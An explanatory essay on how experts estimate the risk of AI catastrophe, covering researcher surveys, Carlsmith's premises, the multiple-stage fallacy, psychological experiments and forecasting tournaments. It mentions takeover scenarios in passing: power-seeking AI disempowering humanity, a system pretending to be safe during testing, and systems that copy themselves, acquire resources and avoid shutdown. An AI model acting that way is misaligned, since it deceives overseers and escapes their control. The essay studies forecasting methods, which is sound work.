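O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that only 3% of researchers put existential risk first, and that most see AI as a fairly normal technology. The 3% depends on how they categorized the answers. Their "disempowerment" category includes a worry that humans will eventually be disempowered as AI systems become more capable, which AI Impacts would count if it were permanent and severe. Answers about keeping AI under human control are in a separate alignment category. Together, the existential risk, alignment and disempowerment categories cover up to 8.4% of answers, which is still a small minority.

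The result doesn't contradict AI Impacts' median of 5%. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of human extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts' respondents had similar priorities. When they rated eleven possible problems, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other problem. Grace and colleagues also ranked the problems by how many people felt extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came about seventh.

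The team's summary, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". The survey can't support that answer, because a question about people's greatest worry gives no information about their second or third. Another finding is consistent with a link between researchers' expectations and their worries. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

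The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues write that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts replies that University College London's response rate was 4%, against 15% for its own survey, and that the team excluded a fifth of the completed responses. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which is the share of invited people who started the survey. The 4% counts only the analysed responses, which were 4.3% of the invitations. AI Impacts' 15% counts anyone who answered at least one question, so the fairest comparison is with the 7.6%.

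### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has objected that AI Impacts' questions presuppose the danger they ask about. This objection best fits the question about long-run effects, where respondents must assume that machines will be able to do every task, and human extinction is the example of an extremely bad result. A researcher who thinks such machines are impossible can't say so in the answer. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven added, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the scenarios don't specify what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist.

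AI Impacts' main reply is that it tested several framings. All four versions of the question had medians of 5% or 10%, even though only the one about long-run effects told people to assume high-level machine intelligence. Half the respondents had also answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction. People who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, as everyone else.

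The respondents don't seem to have felt obliged to accept the danger. On the question about long-run effects, 36% gave zero probability to extremely good outcomes, extremely bad ones or both. The last of AI Impacts' points is strong evidence that campaigners didn't produce the 5% by answering in large numbers. But the wording may still have had an effect, because people who have never thought about a subject are the most likely to be influenced by how a question is worded.

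The framings AI Impacts tested were also very similar. Three of the four use the same phrase about extinction and disempowerment, and all four ask for a percentage. Larger changes had much larger effects. Asking about occupations instead of tasks added 69 years to the forecast, asking for probabilities instead of years doubled the forecast wait, and a "1 in X" scale with examples cut the public's median estimate by a factor of 750,000. AI Impacts hasn't reported trying changes of that size on its extinction questions, so its claim that the 5% is robust holds only for small changes in wording.

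University College London's question also makes an assumption, which is that something about AI worries the respondent. Only 1.4% of the answers were that nothing did. Asking the same researchers both the open question and the probability question would show how many of those who worry most about misinformation also give extinction a 5% chance.

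## Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Most respondents to the surveys of AI researchers gave one percentage for a whole series of future events. A forecaster can instead list what would have to happen, estimate each part and combine the results. This method, called decomposition, shows which beliefs a figure depends on and where two people disagree. But the choice of steps can change the answer, just as the wording of a question can.

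### The chain rule

Suppose that a catastrophe requires three events, A, B and C. The chain rule of probability gives

*P*(A and B and C) = *P*(A) × *P*(B given A) × *P*(C given A and B)

The events don't have to be independent for this to hold. But forecasters have to estimate each probability assuming the earlier steps have already happened, and they can be badly wrong if they forget this.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. In a dangerous world each of the three steps has a 90% chance, and in a safe world each has a 10% chance. Taken separately, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. But if A happens, the world is probably dangerous, so the chance of B rises to 82%. If B happens too, the chance of C rises to 89%. The correct product is 50% × 82% × 89%, or about 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

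### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to break AI catastrophe into steps is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems with the wrong objectives take power from humanity by 2070. The estimate specifies the event, the date and the role of AI, and it isn't conditional on advanced AI being built.

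The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what they would gain from power over people. Each premise below assumes that the ones above it are true.

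| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
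| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the first figure on his own forecast of AI progress and invited readers to substitute theirs. He gave the second premise a 20% chance of being false, mainly because collections of narrow, specialised programs might be able to do most of the work without planning or strategic awareness.

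He found the third premise harder to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need a system that behaves well in the situations it meets, and they can limit its abilities and monitor it. He also expected testing to expose many faults before deployment, unless a system successfully pretended to be safe.

On the fourth premise, he expected smaller accidents to give warning, and companies and governments to have strong reasons to avoid damage on that scale. But he also expected some developers to be careless and others to follow them for fear of being left behind. The fifth premise goes much further than the fourth, whose trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

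Carlsmith said he would raise the total by perhaps a percentage point or two to allow for power-seeking that didn't fit all six premises. He left out other kinds of catastrophe, such as those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. He also had doubts about the exercise as a whole, because such specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong and because most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it. Both are reasons to suspect that the estimate is too high.

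In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, but modest increases in the probabilities of the premises could have produced it. Raising each of the first five by about a seventh, so that 65% becomes 74% and 40% becomes 46%, would take the product from 5% to 10%. Raising only the first premise, even to 100%, would take it to 7.9%.

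### How errors multiply

The estimate is a product, so modest errors in the same direction at each step combine into a large one. Multiplying the first five probabilities by 1.25 gives about 16%, and dividing them by 1.25 gives about 1.7%. The higher result is about nine times the lower, yet few people could confidently say whether the probability in premise 5 is 32%, 40% or 50%.

In those cases, every error goes the same way. If the five errors were independent and each typically a factor of 1.25, some would cancel out, and the product would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.6. The estimate would then usually fall between about 3% and 8.5%. So the main danger is a bias that affects every step, such as general optimism about engineers or a habit of avoiding high probabilities.

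When Carlsmith entered low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

Reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities for the same premises, and their totals ranged even more widely. The philosopher David Thorstad put the third premise at 0.1% and the fifth at 0.5%, which brought his total down to 0.00002%. Daniel Kokotajlo's figures multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, so he evidently thought the six premises missed much of the risk.

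People who give the same total probability of catastrophe can disagree widely about the steps behind it. David Wallace and an anonymous reviewer both arrived at about 2%. Wallace thought APS systems had only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070, but that if the first three premises held, there was a 95% chance of a trillion dollars of damage. The reviewer put these probabilities at 90% and 10%. A survey that asked only for the probability of catastrophe would have missed this disagreement. The separate estimates show that a breakthrough in AI would worry Wallace much more than it would worry the reviewer.

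### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think that long chains of this kind make almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks catastrophe very likely, named this error in *The multiple stage fallacy*, a post about a forecast of American politics.

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%. Silver's figures for the last two stages implied at most 25%.

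A longer statement of the argument, *Multiple stage fallacy*, explains how such a forecast goes wrong:

- People estimate the later stages for the world as it looks today, although those stages matter only if the earlier ones have happened.
- Even people who know this adjust too little. Imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their view less than watching him do it.
- A stage on the list may be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth stage.
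- People avoid probabilities close to 100%, so every extra stage lowers the product.

The last problem can arise without any false belief about the event. Someone who avoids giving any step a probability above 80% can't reach an overall probability above 11% with ten steps, or above about 1% with twenty.

The Trump example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yudkowsky picked it after the forecast had started to look bad, and 2% events sometimes happen. *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes that a low probability may have been reasonable in August 2015. Its stronger objection is to the 25%, because an observer who had seen Trump pass four stages should have concluded that he was a much stronger candidate than he had seemed.

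*Multiple stage fallacy* also recommends against step-by-step estimates altogether. That is hard to accept, since a catastrophe that really needs six things to happen is less likely than any one of them. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's step-by-step estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) an "egregious example" of the fallacy. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) agreed that people could misuse the method.

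Carlsmith listed much the same biases in his report, but argued that short arguments have the opposite weakness. Someone who estimates the probability of the conclusion directly, or in one or two steps, may overlook how many things have to go wrong. In AI Impacts' survey, the narrower question about loss of control got a higher median than the broader one, which gives his argument some support.

To see whether the number of premises had affected him, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three:

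| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 85% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed systems take power from humanity on a scale that is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 5% | 77% |

Carlsmith's product hardly changed, which is evidence against the idea that the three extra premises had lowered it. But he already knew his six-premise answer and was trying to be consistent with it, and he wrote that the exercise probably did little to remove the bias. A better test would divide the argument into different numbers of steps for people who hadn't seen it before.

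The other column comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he thought that even 77% was a bit too low, because he had probably fallen for the multiple-stage fallacy himself and because disasters could happen in ways the three premises don't cover. Yet he didn't think the fallacy explained most of the disagreement. His product is about 17 times Carlsmith's, and nearly all of the difference comes from the second and third premises, where they disagreed about how hard it would be to make AI safe and how well society would respond.

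### Routes that miss a step

Even if the estimates for all six premises were perfect, their product would be only the probability that humanity suffers a catastrophe by that route. Carlsmith therefore called it a lower bound on the total risk, and gave examples of other routes, such as a company releasing a dangerous system by accident or researchers building one out of curiosity without any strong incentive.

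*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the missing part into its formula. In slightly simplified form,

*P*(existential outcome) = *P*(C) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(existential outcome without C)

Here C is a specified catastrophe that affects all of civilisation, and *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids every permanent outcome on the list once C has happened. If C had a 10% chance and *Q* were 80%, the first part would be 2%. A further 3% chance that people gradually lose control of their future without such a catastrophe would bring the total to 5%. The paper gives no estimates of its own, but it requires anyone who drops the last term to assume explicitly that it is zero.

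*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) divides a sudden catastrophe into six conditions. In the full chain, a rapid rise in an AI system's intelligence gives it dangerous knowledge, which it uses to gain control over the world. Each step can be fast, taking minutes to a couple of weeks, or slow, taking months or years. But a system that already has the knowledge, or already controls something dangerous, could cause a catastrophe without its intelligence rising first. Multiplying the probabilities of all six conditions would leave out these shorter routes.

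Soares and the forecaster Eli Lifland take this further in their reviews. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland objected that Carlsmith had framed the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, when the aim should be to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Lifland's framing requires humanity to get several things right, whereas in Carlsmith's any one false premise is enough for safety.

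The same cautious, middling probabilities can produce a high or low estimate of risk, depending on which outcome the forecaster divides into steps. Suppose that safety requires five achievements and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance. The chance of achieving all five is 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of failure. If catastrophe instead requires five steps and the forecaster gives each an 80% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 33%.

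*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the corresponding risk of listing many routes to disaster. The probabilities of mutually exclusive routes add up, so a small overestimate for each becomes a large overestimate of the total. Someone unwilling to assign any route less than 1% will give twenty routes a total of at least 20%, however far-fetched they are.

### A car that won't start

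Psychologists have tested whether people notice what a list leaves out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment they published in 1978 using fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to show how a system can fail. Their tree showed why a car might not start.

They asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed because the car wouldn't start, and to estimate how many each cause would account for. A group of 93 saw the full tree, with six named causes and a seventh category, "all other problems". Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees with three of the named causes removed. The researchers told everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility.

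| Cause | Full tree | Tree without starter, ignition or mischief | Tree without battery, fuel or engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | |
| Starting system | 20% | | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | |
| Ignition system | 14% | | 34% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | |
| Mischief | 5% | | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| What "all other" should have been | | 47% | 61% |

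Students who saw a shortened tree mostly didn't notice the gaps. They moved only 16% of the missing causes' share to "all other problems" with one tree and 28% with the other, and gave the rest to the causes still listed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start.

Slovic and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average, and called them almost as insensitive as the students. Their results were a little better than that suggests. The mechanics who saw the full tree gave 6% to "all other problems". With the starter, ignition and mischief removed, that figure should have risen to 44% but reached only 22%. The mechanics therefore transferred about two-fifths of the missing share, compared with about a sixth for the students who saw the same tree. But only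 29 mechanics took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject made a smaller error, but still made one.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and found that the main one was availability. People judge a cause likely if examples come easily to mind, and a diagram brings to mind the causes it shows. Ambiguity about which category a cause belonged to made the error worse.

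These experiments support half of the case against long chains. They suggest that someone who has just read six detailed premises will allow too little for catastrophes that don't fit them, so Carlsmith's allowance of a percentage point or two may be too small. We have no full fault tree for AI catastrophe to check it against, while a car mechanic can count real breakdowns. The experiments don't show that people underestimate a product, because the branches of a fault tree are alternative causes, any of which is enough to stop the car, whereas Carlsmith's premises all have to be true together.

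### Unpacking an event

The psychologists Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a more general account. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. A person weighs the support for a hypothesis H against the support for its alternative A:

judged *P*(H) = *s*(H) ÷ (*s*(H) + *s*(A))

Here *s* is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for a description. Dividing a description into specific cases, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, brings more evidence to mind. Unpacking H therefore raises the judged probability of H, and unpacking A lowers it.

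In one experiment, participants estimated a 58% probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. Others judged the causes separately, and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes. These three categories cover all natural causes, but their probabilities add up to 73%.

Tversky and Koehler told participants to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that number of children. The average answers for the different digits added up to more than 100%, even though the question contained no hint about the answer. This rules out the explanation that people raised their answers because they took a researcher's question about cancer as a hint that cancer was common.

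Unpacking can also make a judgement more accurate. In the American death statistics that Slovic and colleagues used in the 1970s, disease caused about 92% of deaths from disease, accidents, homicide and suicide. The participants who judged natural causes in parts were therefore closer to the truth than those who judged them as a whole.

The theory predicts that Carlsmith's layout would lower readers' estimates. Each premise invites readers to think of reasons it might be false, so the layout presents one path to catastrophe and at least six ways to escape it. A report that listed six routes to catastrophe and treated survival as the one remaining possibility should raise their estimates. Carlsmith rewrote his premises so that each described something going well, and got the same 95% chance of survival. But the rewritten premises follow the same steps, and each probability is 100% minus the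 original.

Stating a probability for each route can undo the effect. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, people who read about several ways an outcome could happen, with the chance of each, thought the outcome less likely than people who hadn't seen the list. In its six experiments, at least part of this difference came from a small share of participants who gave very low answers, apparently because they didn't realise that the chances add up. Explaining the figures made the difference smaller. So a writer who lists ten routes to catastrophe at 1% each could leave some readers thinking that the total risk is about 1%.

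These results come from questions about cars, deaths and families, so we can't assume the effects would be the same size for AI. Tversky and Koehler also found that the sum of the parts exceeded the whole by more when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. People forecasting a single event have no frequencies to judge, so they are probably prone to the larger error.

### The same attack estimated twice

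*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contains a rare case of one team using both methods to estimate the same quantity, the chance that attackers using AI take over an organisation's computer network. Security analysts divide such an attack into phases, known as a kill chain, and the attack works only if every phase succeeds.

Multiplying the probabilities for the phases gave 8.4%. The team also estimated the probability for the whole attack directly from evidence about the abilities of a recent AI model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and got 60%, about seven times as high. The team calls the gap an open question and uses the 60% in its estimates of harm.

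The gap is in the direction that Yudkowsky would predict. An AI system that can get through the early phases is probably good at the later ones too, and phase estimates that don't fully allow for this will give too low a total probability when multiplied. But the two figures also come from different sources. The phase probabilities are from a 2025 study by Barrett and colleagues, so they may describe weaker AI. Testers can also try a network attack repeatedly, which makes the direct estimate much more trustworthy than a direct estimate of extinction would be.

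### "Dissolving" the risk

Carlsmith gave each premise a single number, although he was very unsure of those numbers. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates replaced them with distributions, which show a range of possible values and how likely each is. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 1.6%, and he thought it more likely than not that the true risk was below 3%. He entered the essay in a competition run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation that had used a range of 7% to 35%.

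The 3% result depends on a property of products. Suppose again that a catastrophe takes three steps, and that each has either a 10% or a 90% chance, but this time the three are unrelated. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Steps with a 90% chance | Combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| All three | 1 | 73% |

The average risk is 12.5%, the same as if each step had a fixed 50% probability. But half of the eight combinations have a risk below 1%, and only one is above the average. Bates summed this up as "means are misleading". He argued that learning whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world is more useful than refining the average, because the two worlds call for different precautions.

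That is sensible advice about research, but it doesn't lower the probability of catastrophe. For someone who believed the table, a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens would be $12.50, even though the ticket is nearly worthless in most of the combinations.

Bates's 1.6% is low because it is a geometric mean of odds, a kind of average that gives more weight to very small values. Applied to the table, this method would give 3.2% instead of 12.5%. In the comments on the forum version of *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader who worked at the foundation asked whether any meaning of probability would justify averaging over possible worlds this way. Another defended the method as a good default for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people, which is a different task from averaging over one person's uncertainty.

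Other critics objected that the distributions covered uncertainty about the numbers but not about the structure of the model. Bates had assumed that Carlsmith's premises correctly described how a catastrophe would happen, and he conceded in reply that he had treated this structure as fixed. An error in the structure could make an estimate too high or too low, but low estimates are especially sensitive to such errors. If there were an 80% chance that the model was right and the risk was 1.6%, and a 20% chance that it was wrong and the risk was 30%, the overall risk would be about 7.3%, which is within the Future Fund's range.

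The steps may also be correlated. In the table they are independent, and the average is 12.5%. If one unknown, such as how hard AI is to control, determined all three, the average would be 36.5%, as in the example of the dangerous and safe worlds. Carlsmith had tried sampling from distributions himself, and noted that this missed some correlations of this kind.

### A job as a chain of tasks

Frey and Osborne's rule was also a conjunction, because it required machines to be able to do all of an occupation's tasks. The labellers didn't multiply probabilities, but they would have run into the same difficulties if they had.

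Accountants have 17 tasks in O*NET. If each had a 95% chance of being automatable and the tasks were independent, the chance that machines could do all 17 would be 42%, well below the 70% threshold for high risk. If the tasks instead all depended entirely on the same advance, such as software that understands documents, the chance would be 95%. The true figure is probably in between, because reading accounts and writing reports need similar abilities, while interviewing employees needs different ones.

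The length of the list matters too. With the same 95% for each task and independent tasks, an occupation described in 8 tasks would score 66%, and the same work described in 30 tasks would score 21%. The occupation would look safer only because someone had divided the work more finely.

The labellers made an exception for work that firms could simplify, which allowed for one kind of route to automation that the conjunction left out. This made the conjunction less strict, but each labeller had to imagine what firms might do.

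## Who is asked and how their answers are combined

Carlsmith's reviewers all assessed the same argument, yet their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Anyone who wants a single figure from such a group has to choose a rule for combining the answers. Suppose five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
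| Mean | (0.1 + 1 + 5 + 20 + 50) ÷ 5 | 15% |
| Median | The middle answer | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Fifth root of the product of the five odds, turned back into a probability | 4% |
| Share who give 10% or more | 2 of 5 people | 40% |

The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so the five odds are 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1. Their product is about 0.00000013, and its fifth root is 0.042. Odds of 0.042 correspond to a probability of 0.042 ÷ 1.042, or 4.0%.

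Someone who thinks that one of the five answers is right, but has no idea which, should use the mean, which gives each answer a weight of a fifth. High answers dominate the mean. The 20% and 50% answers account for 70 of the 76.1 percentage points in the sum. If the most sceptical person moved from 0.1% to one in a million, the mean would fall only from 15.22% to 15.20%.

The median is the middle answer, which protects it against typing errors and people who exaggerate. But it also doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from the middle. If the two most worried people raised their answers to 99%, the median would still be 5%.

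Bates applied the geometric mean of odds to one person's uncertainty, but it is usually used to combine the forecasts of several people. It treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as the step from 1% to 10%, so very low answers affect the result as much as high ones. It also gives the same result whether people update on shared evidence before or after pooling. If all five people learn something that doubles their odds, the pooled figure becomes 7.8% either way, whereas the arithmetic mean gives 22% if they update first and 26% if they pool first. The weakness of the geometric mean is its sensitivity to tiny answers. If the most sceptical person moved to one in a million, the result would drop from 4% to 1%, and a single answer of zero would make it zero.

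The 40% is a threshold statistic, like the share of jobs at high risk, and measures only how common serious worry is within the group. If the person who answered 5% had answered 10%, the share would be 60%.

Forecasters use several of these rules. Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, takes the geometric mean of its members' probabilities. For accidental biological or chemical disasters, three members gave 10%, 2% and 0.8%, and the group published 2.6%. The arithmetic mean would have been 4.3%. Samotsvety also publishes the individual answers, so readers can combine them differently.

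No rule for combining answers can recover how sure each person was. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from a think tank at Georgetown University, proposes asking people separately how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against. The first number is the "belief", and 100% minus the second is the "plausibility". Someone who rates the evidence as 5% for and 55% against has a belief of 5% and a plausibility of 45%. The 40-point gap represents what they don't know, which a single answer of 5% would hide.

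### The 2022 tournament

The choice of forecasters can matter more than the rule for combining their answers. The 0.38% and 3% estimates for human extinction come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts the same questions (Karger et al., 2023, *Forecasting Existential Risks*). The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who studied threats to humanity in general.

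The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts. In the last stage, participants read another team's summary of its arguments and could change their forecasts again.

The organisers wanted participants to persuade each other as well as to be accurate, and according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives also favoured written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Rewarding accuracy was easy for questions about the next year or two, but forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the forecaster. For the distant questions, the organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting what the other forecasters would answer. This gives people a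 reason to take the task seriously, but a forecaster can do well by predicting the others' answers even if those answers are wrong.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

Superforecasters and AI experts disagree mostly about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity. If it did, the medians imply that superforecasters would put the chance of extinction at about 18% and AI experts at about 25%. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for extinction from nuclear weapons and disease, but the gap was much larger for AI.

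Opinions differed even more within each group. The highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, and some superforecasters answered exactly zero, so a geometric mean of their answers would be zero. The question's background material may also have influenced the answers, since it listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, four of which gave 5%.

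Participants wrote millions of words to each other, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the study, that neither group had materially changed the other's views.

In theory, that is strange. The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same prior beliefs must agree on a probability once they know each other's probabilities and know that everyone knows them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the theorem assumes a lot, particularly identical starting beliefs. A superforecaster who starts from how rarely the world changes suddenly and an AI researcher who starts from the speed of recent progress don't have those in common. Karger and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their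 opinion, and do so more freely when nothing in their lifetime will prove them wrong. They found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were.

### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk, while others thought the experts had talked too much to people who agreed with them. In April and May 2023, the institute ran another study with fewer people and much more contact between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this study as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

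The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the team expected to answer above 10%. The team began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median concerned participant 31. Each person had a call with someone from the other camp every two weeks and had to summarise the opponent's view.

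The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. "Existential catastrophe" usually also includes futures in which billions of people survive under the control of AI, but their definition leaves these out.

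| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose and their mean fell, so whether they became more or less worried depends on the rule for combining their answers. The gap between the groups also depends on the rule. At the end, the concerned group's median was 167 times the sceptics', and its mean was 52 times theirs.

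The debate also contributed little to the convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited the political response to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public had started to pay attention. Another participant moved some probability from catastrophe to AI takeover, which the definition of catastrophe doesn't necessarily cover.

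Combining the two camps into one figure would be meaningless, because the result depends on the decision to recruit equal numbers of each. Every sceptic finished at 2% or below and every concerned participant at 2.4% or above. The median of all 22 people is therefore 2.2%, and the mean is 12%. With twice as many sceptics holding the same range of views, the median would have been between 0.12% and 2%. With twice as many concerned participants, it would have been between 2.4% and 20%.

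### What the near-term questions explained

The two camps looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants made forecasts for 33 of these, spending ten minutes on each, and spent about an hour on each of four.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points (about 5%).

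An example helps explain why the figure is so small. Suppose Ana puts the risk at 25% and Ben puts it at 1%, and both think there is a 20% chance that testers will find the dangerous abilities. If testers find them, Ana will move to 45% and Ben to 4%. Each person's estimate today must equal the average of their two possible later estimates, weighted by probability, so if testers don't find the abilities, Ana must move to 20% and Ben to 0.25%. The gap between them is now 24 points. It has a 20% chance of widening to 41 points and an 80% chance of narrowing to 19.75, so the expected gap is still 24 points.

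Learning the answer can be expected to narrow the gap only if Ana and Ben disagree about how likely each answer is. For the expected effect to be large, they would have to expect very different things by 2030, and the sceptics and the concerned participants mostly didn't. In its summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute makes a similar point, that if one question could settle a large disagreement, people would already disagree less. Despite the 5% figure, evidence before 2030 could still move one camp a long way if the answer came as a surprise.

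Sceptics and concerned participants agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. The groups also gave similar answers, 30% and 40%, to the chance that AI would do one of several terrible things within a thousand years, such as halving the population or making most lives miserable. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. If they hold these views consistently, the sceptics' 0.12% reflects how slowly they expect the world to change more than how safe they think AI is. Nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, though, so the agreement may be no more reliable than the disagreement.

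### Who becomes an expert on AI risk

Both of the institute's studies compared superforecasters with people who had chosen to study AI or its dangers. That choice alone can create a gap between the two groups' estimates. For example, a group of 1,000 machine-learning researchers might include 900 who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 100 who put it at 30%. If one in five of the worried researchers and one in a hundred of the others move into safety work, the new field has 20 people at 30% and 9 at 1%. Its median estimate is 30%, compared with 1% for the original thousand, even though nobody has learned anything about the risk.

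Studying AI safety may change researchers' views on the risk, but their existing views may also have led them to the field. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these two effects. That would require questioning the same people before they choose a specialty and again some years later.

It isn't obvious who should count as an expert. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* recounts how Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the issues than the philosopher Nick Bostrom and staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Open Philanthropy then made AI safety a priority, and years later it helped choose the concerned side of the adversarial collaboration. This makes the field less independent of its founders' views, though it doesn't make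 Open Philanthropy's recommendations bad, since a funder of a small field knows the people in it.

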